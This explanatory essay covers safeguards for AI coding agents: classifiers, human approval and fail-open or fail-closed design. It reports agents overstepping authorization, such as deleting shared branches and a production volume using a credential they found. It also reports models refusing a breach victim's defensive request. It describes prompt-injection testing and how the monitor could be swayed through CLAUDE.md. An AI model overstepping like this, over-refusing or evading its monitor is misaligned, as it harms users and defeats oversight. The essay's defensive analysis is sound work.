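Fixed rules work poorly when the decision depends on what the user intended. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The delete command is the same whether or not the user wanted it, so a rule based on the command alone can't distinguish the two cases.

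Claude Code's auto mode gives such decisions to a language model. Anthropic launched it as a research preview in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it only in isolated environments. Each proposed action goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules run first. They can block the action, require the user's approval or allow it, as they do for file reads and edits inside the project.
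2. The remaining actions go to the classifier. At launch this was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model with written instructions and more than 20 default rules on what to block.
3. In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers no, the action runs.
4. If it answers yes, a second stage examines the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

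The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also does not see the agent's tool results, because attackers can plant instructions there.

If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, a classifier that sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic found in tests that showing the classifier everything made it worse at catching overeager actions, where an agent goes beyond what the user authorized. The classifier missed the fewest of these when it saw only the commands, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

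#### The first results

Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show what the second stage adds:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reverses about 95 percent of the first stage's wrong blocks, but it also allows about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, adding the second stage reduces total harm only when a missed harmful action does less than about 780 times as much harm as a wrong block. That is probably true for most coding tasks. But PocketOS's 30-hour outage lasted 10,800 times as long as a ten-second retry, so the stricter first stage would be the better veto holder for commands that can destroy a production database.

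In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

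#### The classifier against Anderson's demands

The classifier only partly meets the requirement that the system always consult it. Anthropic lets users keep narrow rules that allow particular commands, and those commands skip the classifier even when they include a destructive option that the rule's author didn't foresee. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but this takes longer.

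Claude Code's classifier is also only partly tamper-proof. Claude Code ignores classifier settings stored in a project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own permissions. But the classifier reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent that is often stored in the same folder. Anyone who can edit that file can influence both the agent and the classifier that checks it.

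Nobody can verify a large language model line by line, so the classifier fails the third demand, and the evidence for it has to come from tests. In 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier by inserting simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent in a re-test.

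Anthropic had seen some of those attacks and could prepare for them, so a separate set that it never saw provides better evidence. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore carried over to new attacks of a similar kind, though a different team might find other weaknesses.

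A test by Trajectory Labs shows that a reviewer's value depends on the agent it checks. None of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 percent of the attacks succeeded when the model had full access and 5.83 percent when Codex's reviewer was on, which suggests that the reviewer stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

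### How well do people review commands?

A person who knows the project can judge whether the user consented to an action, which is the hardest question for the classifier. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change, and Anthropic reports that they approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so this figure alone does not show how carefully people check.

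Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

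The testers rejected 13.6 percent of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. People caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change.

The classifier stopped 800 commands that the person let through, and the person stopped six that the classifier let through. If both had held a veto, they would have caught 89.6 percent, barely more than the classifier alone. A second veto holder who approves almost everything adds very little, even if their errors differ from the classifier's.

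The size of the gap probably depends on the study's design. The testers had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose company's database is at stake, but knowing that they were under evaluation may have made them more careful. The swapped command was also clearly dangerous and had no basis in the tester's request. That probably made it easier for the classifier to catch than real overeager actions, where some sign of consent often misleads it. The study did not report how many harmless commands either side would have blocked, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product that performed better.

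Records of real use support the same conclusion, but less firmly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have worked on riskier systems. The safety systems may also have flagged the two kinds of session at different rates.

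None of this shows that people are poor reviewers in general. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of requests to run a command. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. A plan appears rarely and describes the work in terms that the user cares about, whereas approval requests can arrive by the hundred in a day. (Many users respond by changing their settings to skip the requests altogether.)

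This also explains why Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The study measured people clicking through a stream of requests, so its 13.6 percent figure is weak evidence of how well someone would review one database migration a week with time to read it.

By Anderson's requirements, a person is a weak veto holder. Even if the system always consults them, after 50 requests their approval often involves no real check. An agent or an attacker can persuade them, and nobody can verify their judgment in advance. But a person can have authority that a classifier lacks. The owner of a database can decide whether to accept the risk of a change, while a classifier can only estimate whether the owner accepts it.

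### Blocking on a cautious estimate of harm

Claude Code's classifier outputs yes or no, so designers can't apply the threshold C / (C + H) to it directly. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm and blocks an action when the estimate exceeds a limit.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the idea with a committee of experts. Each expert has a theory that fits the evidence, and one theory is true, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates, the others may outweigh the expert with the true theory. If it uses the highest estimate of harm, it can't underestimate the danger, but one implausible theory could block everything. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among the reasonably plausible theories.

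It ranks the theories by their posterior probability, which is how likely each one is given the data so far. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The rule is then:

**Block if the highest P(harm) among the theories kept is above the limit**

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the risk of an action under each is 0.1, 1 and 40 percent, respectively. The average risk is about 4.4 percent. If α is 0.05, the guardrail keeps all three theories and uses 40 percent. If α is 0.2, it drops the third theory and uses 1 percent, which is less cautious than using the average. The choice of α can therefore matter more than the limit.

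#### What the guarantee requires

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action at every step stays at or below this highest estimate. This holds if α is smaller than δ times the probability that the system gave the true theory before seeing any data. If that probability was 1 percent and the designers want 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.0005. The guardrail then has to include very unlikely theories in its estimate, and almost any action looks dangerous under one of them.

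An experiment showed the same tension. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an "explosion" that ended the game. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. The cautious estimate comes with a proof that the average lacks, but it brought no clear practical gain in this small test.

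The guarantee also assumes that the true theory is among those considered and that the system can calculate the probabilities correctly, but a real guardrail would have to estimate them with a neural network. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that the guardrail be a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world but pursues no goals.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a predictor might work. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions, so it should have no incentive to understate a danger to influence what happens. The guardrail estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm compared with withholding it, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. Designers can lower the blocking threshold to allow for error.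 If the estimates are never off by more than half a percentage point, blocking at 0.5 percent catches every answer whose correct estimate is above 1 percent.

That margin depends on calibration. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, about 1 percent of the actions it rates as having a 1 percent risk of harm turn out to be harmful. Bengio and colleagues assume in their 2026 argument that, with enough computing power, the predictor's errors become small on nearly all the questions it receives in use. They acknowledge that it may remain overconfident on rare questions, and their proof doesn't cover deliberate attacks. A veto holder needs more than good calibration on ordinary questions, because attackers look for those rare questions and an agent that keeps trying new routes may come across them by accident.

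Even a perfectly calibrated predictor will underestimate a hazard that its data contain no sign of, and the proof does not cover this case. Like wrong blocks, small risks add up over a long task. If each action has an independent 0.5 percent risk of causing harm, 100 actions have a 39 percent chance of causing harm at least once. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole task a risk budget and dividing it among the actions.

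#### Does the guard have to be as capable as the agent?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter weaker than the model it protects can't reliably block all harmful prompts. It also raises the question of why anyone would keep an untrusted agent if the guard has to be as capable and could do the work instead.

One answer is that the predictor and the agent have different jobs. Bengio's predictor estimates consequences but does not choose actions, so a user who wants something done still needs an agent, and capability alone does not make that agent trustworthy. The cost argument is harder to dismiss, because running two equally capable models for every action could double the computing bill.

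The theorem concerns prompts, whose meaning an attacker can hide from a weaker component. It is harder to hide what a typed action does. A request to delete a volume must name the operation and the volume before the server can carry it out, whatever reasoning produced the request. A much weaker component can recognize such a request, provided that those fields are enough to show the danger.

### Which decision suits which holder?

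A fixed rule should hold the veto wherever a program can decide from the details of the action itself, such as the tool, file, recipient or server. Fixed rules are the only option that can meet all three of Anderson's requirements, and checking every action against them takes almost no time or compute. If a company never wants an agent to delete its backups, it has no reason to rely on a classifier that will sometimes miss an attempt to do so.

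Classifiers suit frequent decisions that depend on context, such as whether a request to tidy up covers a particular deletion. Fixed rules can't settle these decisions, and there are too many for a person to review with care. The damage from a miss should be limited or reversible, because even good classifiers normally miss several percent of harmful actions. A calibrated estimate of harm would let designers make the classifier stricter when the potential harm is greater, but nobody has shown that such estimates stay accurate under attack.

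People should decide rare questions about what they want and which risks they accept. Each request makes them less likely to read the next one, so designers should use rules and classifiers to limit how many requests reach a person.

The PocketOS deletion involved all three kinds of decision. Deciding whether the agent should use an access token it happened to find required context, and Claude Code's classifier has default rules against searching for credentials in this way. A fixed rule was enough to recognize a command to delete a production volume, but it could not establish whether Crane wanted the volume deleted. It should therefore have blocked the command until he confirmed it.

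## What should happen when the veto holder fails, or when stopping is itself dangerous?

A component can enforce a rule, such as blocking a deletion until the owner confirms it, only while the component is running. Guard models run on servers, which can crash, lose their network connections or run out of capacity, so designers have to decide what happens to a request when no verdict arrives. The system fails open if it lets the request through and fails closed if it blocks the request.

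### The cost of an outage

A guard model that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. During those hours, users have no service if the system fails closed and an unguarded service if it fails open. Outages add up when a request has to pass several guards. With three such guards failing independently, a system that fails closed would be down for about 26 hours a year.

Without verdicts, the system can only block everything or allow everything. Blocking everything, or failing closed, is better when the ratio (b × H) / ((1 − b) × C) is above 1, as it was for a committee choosing between those two policies. Suppose ten in a million requests are harmful, H is 10,000 C, and about 1,000 requests arrive while the guard model is down. The expected loss is about 1,000 C if the system blocks them all and about 100 C if it allows them all, because on average they include only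 0.01 harmful requests.

In this example, failing open does a tenth as much harm as failing closed, even though the guard model, when it works, prevents 180 times as much harm as its wrong blocks cause. A veto can therefore be well worth having without justifying an outage when it fails. Failing closed becomes the better choice only when H exceeds about 100,000 C.

This calculation assumes that outages are independent of the requests. But TianPan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) warns that teams usually give guard models only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the guard saturates first when traffic surges. An outage at the busiest hour affects more than 0.1 percent of requests. Attackers who cause or notice an outage will also send more harmful requests while it lasts. If the base rate rises from 10 to 100 per million, failing open loses its advantage.

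C also depends on how long the outage lasts. After a timeout of a few seconds, users can try again, but an outage that lasts a working day may make them miss a deadline.

### What current products do

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that fails open. Azure OpenAI, which runs OpenAI's models, checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it. The response has the normal success code and an error message in a separate field, so developers who don't check that field won't know the filter never ran.

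Algolia, a search company that also sells tools for building agents, lets content through when its guard model times out, returns an error or reaches a rate limit, so that guard outages don't disrupt its customers' agents. According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, if a coding agent can't reach the gateway of Cisco's guard, the tool call runs with a warning unless the customer has turned on a stricter setting that blocks the call.

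Claude Code's auto mode, the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, fails closed. If the classifier is unavailable or gives an unreadable answer, the action does not run. The agent usually retries within seconds and can read files or do other work in the meantime. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Anthropic's servers do the checking, the agent's turn ends after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

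Failing closed has also caused problems. In older versions of Claude Code, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action it was supposed to check until the user had a new token. The software now refreshes the token and retries once.

These choices roughly follow the ratio. An agent loses little by postponing a shell command, but running the command might delete a database. A chatbot that can't answer is useless to its user, and the model behind Azure's filter will refuse some harmful requests anyway. Cisco's default is harder to justify, because its guard checks the same kinds of tool calls as auto mode. That default makes sense only if the agent has another working check.

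### When a database doesn't answer

Database engineers faced this problem long before guard models existed. A bank transfer may take money from an account in one database and add it to an account in another, and either both changes must happen or neither. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe the classic solution, two-phase commit, in which a coordinator collects votes from the participating databases:

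1. The coordinator asks each participant to prepare.
2. A participant that is able to make its change saves it to permanent storage and replies "prepared". A participant that has not yet prepared can abort instead, and the whole transaction then has to abort.
3. If every participant has prepared, the coordinator records a decision to commit and tells them all to make their changes final. If any participant aborts or takes too long to reply, the coordinator tells them all to abort.

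Every participant therefore has a veto, and silence counts as an objection. Blocking a transfer this way rarely does much damage, because no database has made its change final and the bank can try again.

A silent coordinator causes more trouble, because a participant that has replied "prepared" can no longer abort on its own. If the coordinator crashes after everyone has prepared, the participants cannot tell whether it decided to commit or abort, so they have to wait until someone repairs it. A bank's databases would typically keep both accounts locked while they wait.

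Engineers have proposed several remedies. In one, listed in *Fast Commitment for Geo-Distributed Transactions via Decentralized Co-coordinators* (2023), each participant forwards the coordinator's decision to all the others before acting on it. Another is a backup coordinator, but Gray and Lamport point out that designers then have to specify what a participant should do when two machines both act as coordinator. If one orders a commit and the other an abort, money could leave one account without reaching the other.

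#### How Paxos Commit avoids the wait

Paxos lets a group of computers agree on a value even if some of them fail. Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit protocol uses it to record each participant's vote on several machines, called acceptors. With 2F + 1 acceptors, the protocol can continue when any F of them fail, so three acceptors tolerate one failure.

Each participant sends its vote to the acceptors, and the vote becomes final once a majority of them accept it. The transaction commits only if every participant's final vote is "prepared". A leader collects the results and announces the outcome, but the outcome no longer depends on that one machine.

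If the leader crashes, a new one queries a majority of the acceptors for what they have accepted. Any two majorities share at least one acceptor, so the replies include every vote that is already final, and the new leader has to keep those votes. Each attempt is numbered, and an acceptor ignores messages from any attempt numbered lower than the latest one it has joined. Two rival leaders can therefore delay a decision, but they can't cause one database to commit and another to abort.

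A participant that never votes cannot block the others either. After a timeout, the leader tries again to settle the missing vote. If the acceptors' replies show that no vote can already be final, the leader proposes "aborted". It can't invent a "prepared" vote, because only the participant can introduce one.

Paxos Commit lets every participant keep its veto, but it needs more messages than two-phase commit. With five participants, it needs 17 messages to protect against one failure, compared with 12 for two-phase commit. *The Computer System Trail* (2026), an overview of computer systems, often favors keeping two-phase commit and making each participant a group of machines that run Paxos among themselves, so that participants rarely stop responding.

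#### A guard that times out

A guard model that times out is like a participant that never votes. Under both protocols, the system would wait for a limited time and then abort, so it would fail closed. A system that fails open counts the missing vote as approval, which neither protocol allows. Failing open can still be the right choice for a chatbot, whose users may lose more from a blocked request than a bank does from a delayed transfer.

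Designers can also run copies of the guard model on several machines. If two copies each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year. Whether the system stops or continues when it has no working guard then matters much less.

The program that collects the verdicts and starts the action corresponds to the coordinator. If the agent's connection to it breaks at the wrong moment, the agent can't tell whether the action ran. Claude Code has a similar problem when its connection to the model fails after the model has started a tool call. Claude Code doesn't resend the request, because that could run the same tool calls twice.

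Gray and Lamport assume that a failed machine simply stops and never sends wrong answers. A failed guard model may not be so orderly.

### One bad file, two kinds of failure

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and filters out attacks. It uses a machine learning model to give each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or an automated program sent it. Customers can write rules that block requests based on this score.

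*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces that day's failure to a change in a database's access permissions. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file listing the input features for Cloudflare's model. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the software's limit of 200. Because Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes to keep up with new attacks, the bad version quickly reached the whole network.

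Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the software that handles each request, to a new one. The file crashed the new proxy, so visitors to the affected sites saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers with rules against bots therefore blocked many real visitors, while those whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

The new proxy failed closed, although Cloudflare had not intended it to. How the old proxy failed depended on its default score of zero, which happened to mean "bot". If zero had meant "human", the same fault would have let bots through customers' rules. Designers can avoid this by giving a missing score its own value, so that customers' rules can treat it differently from a low score.

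Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. Good and bad versions of the file alternated for a while, so the network kept recovering and failing again. At 13:05 UTC, before they had found the cause, they switched a data store and a login service to an earlier version of the proxy, which had the same fault but did less damage. By 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, they had restored an old copy of the file and most traffic was flowing.

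Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's security systems slowed the repair by keeping staff from the tools they needed. Many customers could not log in to change their settings either, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare bot check, which was also down. An emergency route around a veto holder is of little use if it depends on the same component.

Cloudflare concluded that its proxy should have let traffic through with a default classification when the bot module failed. Before it had finished the changes, a second outage on December 5 affected about 28 percent of its web traffic for 25 minutes. Engineers had used a kill switch to disable an internal testing rule, which exposed an old programming error because they had never used the switch on that type of rule (Cloudflare, 2025). Companies therefore need to test the switch that turns off a check as carefully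 as the check itself.

In 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had adopted a third option, which it calls "fail stale". If new data is unreadable, the system keeps using the last version that worked. If no such version is available, the system fails open or closed depending on the service; bot detection, for example, fails open. A company could likewise return to the previous version of a guard model if an update crashes. This would not help with an overloaded guard, since the previous version would probably be overloaded too.

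### A policy check on every request

Five months before the Cloudflare outage, a failed check in Google's Service Control disrupted Google Cloud around the world. Service Control checks that each request to Google's APIs is authorized and within the customer's usage quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report in full.

On May 29, 2025, Google added a quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, but this did not reveal the fault because the new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. On June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the system, and Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in all regions.

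Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The company had built a "red button" for switching off the new check, and the engineers finished applying it within 40 minutes. In one large region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting servers all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. GitLab, which uses Google Cloud, recorded 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption in its *Incident Review* (2025).

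Google had a separate copy of Service Control in each region, but the copies failed together because they received the same bad data. Two copies of a guard model would also fail together if they shared a faulty settings file, and the figure of 32 seconds a year would then be far too low.

Google decided to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that requests can continue when a check stops working. This is easy to defend for quotas, because a customer who exceeds one for an hour uses some extra computing power, which Google can limit or charge for later. The incident report does not specify whether authorization checks will fail open too. If they did, an outage could expose private data, and nobody could reliably make it private again.

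### When the guard crashes the whole machine

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed the computers it was supposed to protect. The software runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, so that it can block malware as it starts. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update made the software look for a 21st input value when it had only 20. The software read past the end of the list, and because this happened in the kernel, the error crashed the whole computer.

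CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, based on the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then, about 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed and restarted repeatedly, disrupting hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. It took until July 29, ten days after the update, for about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online.

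A policy of failing open could not have solved this for CrowdStrike, because the crash stopped the software that would have carried it out. A guard must be separate enough from the system it protects that the system can keep running without it.

The Cloudflare, Google and CrowdStrike failures all began with new data that reached large numbers of machines at once. Security companies distribute such data quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. After the outages, all three companies committed to releasing new data in stages. The same precaution makes sense for a guard model's rules and thresholds, since a mistake in either could block harmless requests for every user at once. However, a staged release also makes some users wait longer for protection against a new attack.

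### A veto needs a safe place to stop

A veto protects people only if blocking the next step leaves the system in a safe state, meaning one in which it can remain without causing further harm. Failing closed works for a bank transfer because aborting it leaves both accounts with their old balances.

A chatbot can safely stop most conversations at any point, but not all of them. When developers choose to stream answers, Azure OpenAI sends each segment as it is ready and stops if the filter later detects harmful content. Someone who asks how to handle a dangerous cleaning product could receive the mixing instructions but not the warning that follows.

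#### A half-finished database migration

Suppose an agent is moving a million customer orders from an old database table to a new one in 1,000 batches. It copies each batch to the new table, then deletes it from the old one. After the last batch, it will switch the company's website to the new table. If a guard model stops the agent after 400 batches, the website will still be reading the old table and can't find the 400,000 orders that were moved.

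A migration with 1,000 deletions is likely to be interrupted this way, even at Claude Code's low rate of wrong blocks. A guard outage would also interrupt it if the guard fails closed. The agent could try to move the orders back, but that requires more deletions, which the guard model might also block.

Gray and Lamport's protocol prevents this kind of split by letting a participant abort only before any other participant has committed. A veto after that would leave some databases with the change and others without it.

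Designers can apply the same principle to the migration by having the guard model review the whole plan before the first deletion, when stopping is still harmless. Better still, they can rearrange the steps so that the agent copies all the orders while keeping the two tables in sync, checks the copy, switches the website to the new table and deletes the old one last. If the guard model blocks the agent before that deletion, at least one complete table is still in use. The guard model can also judge the deletion, the only irreversible step, separately, so its veto remains useful even if the agent departs from the plan.

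#### A moving vehicle

A car traveling at 30 meters per second (108 kilometers per hour) keeps moving after a guard rejects the main planner's next command. Braking at 6 meters per second squared takes five seconds and 75 meters, and something has to keep steering during that time. A guard that can only reject commands cannot brake or steer.

Braking can be dangerous too. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, their car travels an extra 45 meters. If the gap is 30 meters, braking for a false alarm would cause a collision. Concern about false alarms also shaped the software of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

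A self-driving car therefore needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe place, such as the side of the road. As in Simplex, the control system with a simple verified backup, the backup has to take over while the car can still reach that place. A migration with no safe stopping point similarly needs a tested program that can either finish the job or restore the original data, and that has permission to run even if the guard model is down.

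### Choosing the failure mode

If stopping would not leave the system in a safe state, neither failing open nor failing closed is good enough, and designers need a backup of this kind. If stopping is safe, the choice depends on whether people can undo the harm from an unchecked action and on who can make the check fail:

| | Only internal faults can disable the check | Users or attackers can disable the check |
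|---|---|---|
| **People can undo the harm** | Fail open, keep a record and check the requests later | Fail open for a small number of requests, then fail closed |
| **Nobody can undo the harm** | Fail closed, and run independent copies of the guard to make outages rare | Fail closed, or ask a person who has the authority to decide |

Designers can rarely estimate H to within a factor of ten, but they can use reversibility as a rough substitute. For example, checking whether a company has a working backup of its database usually takes less guesswork than estimating the damage from losing the data.

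The usual base rate doesn't apply to a failure that someone caused on purpose, so it matters who can cause one. The number of requests affected offers a clue to the cause. If the guard model times out on one request while all others go through, something about that request is probably responsible, and blocking it affects only one user. If every request fails at once, an internal fault is more likely, though an attacker may also have overloaded the guard.

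Claude Code's classifier can only check conversations up to a certain length. A user or an agent can reach that limit just by continuing to work, so failing open would leave the longest tasks without a check. Past the limit, Claude Code asks the user to approve or deny the action. If no user is present, the action does not run.

Different customers can need the same check to fail in different ways. If a newspaper's bot filter fails open for an hour, bots may copy some articles that people could read anyway. If a ticket seller's filter fails open as a popular concert goes on sale, bots could buy most of the seats within minutes. Cloudflare expects to let customers choose whether some of its services fail open or closed.

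## What happens when a veto blocks too often?

Many users of AI tools can switch off a check, and every wrong block gives them a reason to. An engineer whose harmless command keeps getting blocked may add an exception for all commands of that kind, and a manager whose team is falling behind may move the team to a product with weaker checks. The veto holder can't block requests it never receives, so making a veto stricter can reduce the harm it prevents.

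### How much protection is left?

A simple model shows how large this effect can be:

**protection = detection rate × share of traffic still checked**

Suppose, for illustration, that a strict guard model detects 99 percent of the harmful requests that reach it, but its wrong blocks push 30 percent of use to places with no check. It would block 0.99 × 0.70, or about 69 percent, of all harmful requests. A milder guard model that detects 90 percent and pushes away only 5 percent of use would block 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent.

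A stricter setting increases protection only if it raises detection by a larger proportion than it reduces the share of traffic still checked. Going from 90 to 99 percent detection is an increase of one tenth, so the strict guard model in the example is better only if it drives away less than about 13.6 percent of use.

The model assumes that harmful and harmless requests stop reaching the check at the same rate. This is reasonable for accidents by coding agents, because a developer who turns off the check for a session turns it off for harmful and harmless actions alike. It fits deliberate misuse less well, since people with harmful requests may be the first to look for another product.

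The model also treats requests that leave the system as unprotected. If the alternative catches half of the harmful ones, total protection rises to about 84 percent with the strict guard model and 88 percent with the milder one, so the milder one is still better, but by much less.

### How developers avoid permission prompts

Coding agents provide good evidence of how often people turn off checks. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

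Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports 5 percent for rules that allow any shell command and another 43 percent for rules that allow any Python or similar program, which is nearly the same in practice. Almost half of all users have largely disabled the prompts for shell commands if these are shares of all users, or about a quarter if they are shares of only the users who wrote rules.

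Users who still get prompts approved 97 percent of them in August 2026, up from the 93 percent that Anthropic reported in March.

Trębacz and colleagues saw the same behavior inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards off.

#### Do the figures apply to classifiers?

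All of these figures concern prompts that ask a person for approval. These prompts interrupt the user even when the action is harmless, whereas a classifier interrupts only when it blocks something, and often not even then. In Trębacz and colleagues' example of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times and the automatic reviewer three times. At ten seconds per interruption, that is two hours compared with half a minute. Far fewer people should want to turn off a check that takes half a minute, so the 25 percent figure is a poor estimate of how many would abandon a classifier.

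The figures do show that people will skip a check even when it protects their own files and their employer's systems, so a classifier that blocks too often could also lose users. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier, used alone, would wrongly block 850 of 10,000 harmless actions. That is more than the 720 interruptions above, although the agent could resolve many of the blocks without the user.

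In the model, how often users skip the check matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. Claude Code's classifier caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human approvers. If users bypass it in a quarter of sessions, and those sessions are as risky as the rest, it would catch only about 67 percent of all dangerous commands. If they bypass it in 5 percent of sessions, it would catch about 85 percent.

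Some companies adopted the classifier for this reason. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who had started building a similar checker himself. His colleagues hated approving permission prompts, but the company considered skipping permissions altogether too dangerous. Anthropic reports that permission fatigue had been pushing engineers at Gusto, a payroll company, toward bypassing the checks.

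Some users also choose stricter checks. One Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they are weak evidence of how most users behave, but they show that some people accept a slower check when they can see what it protects.

### Leaving for another product

Users usually can't turn off a guard model that runs on an AI company's servers, but they can switch to another company's model. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a breach caused by an autonomous agent built with OpenAI technology. Leading American models declined to analyze the attack data because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, according to ChinaTechNews' *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026). Hugging Face instead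 used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

Those refusals prevented no harm, since the request came from the victim of the attack. The American companies also lost a customer for that task and any chance to monitor it. We can't tell from one case what share of users leave, but security researchers had made similar complaints about Fable 5 a month earlier.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that strict limits on cybersecurity work make people less safe overall. In Saxe's view, attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them. They can use open models that are only a few months behind and retrain those models to remove the safeguards. Defenders outnumber attackers and can fix flaws before releasing software, so Saxe wants companies to give defenders the best models, monitor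 their use, and respond quickly to abuse instead of blocking broadly.

The argument depends on how much a few months of progress is worth to an attacker. If the older open model can carry out the same attack, blocking the request on the newer one prevents almost nothing. If only the newest model can find a particular flaw, the block may give defenders with access to that model several months to find and fix the flaw first. A broad veto that also stops defenders wastes much of that time.

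### Uber's one-second delay

Designers may also weaken a check themselves because they expect false alarms. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

The car's software could brake automatically, overriding its own planned route and speed. But when it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

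| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the pedestrian, but the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier movements each time. |
| 1.2 | The software recognized an emergency and suppressed braking. |
| 0.2 | The delay ended. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. |
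| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel. The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour. |

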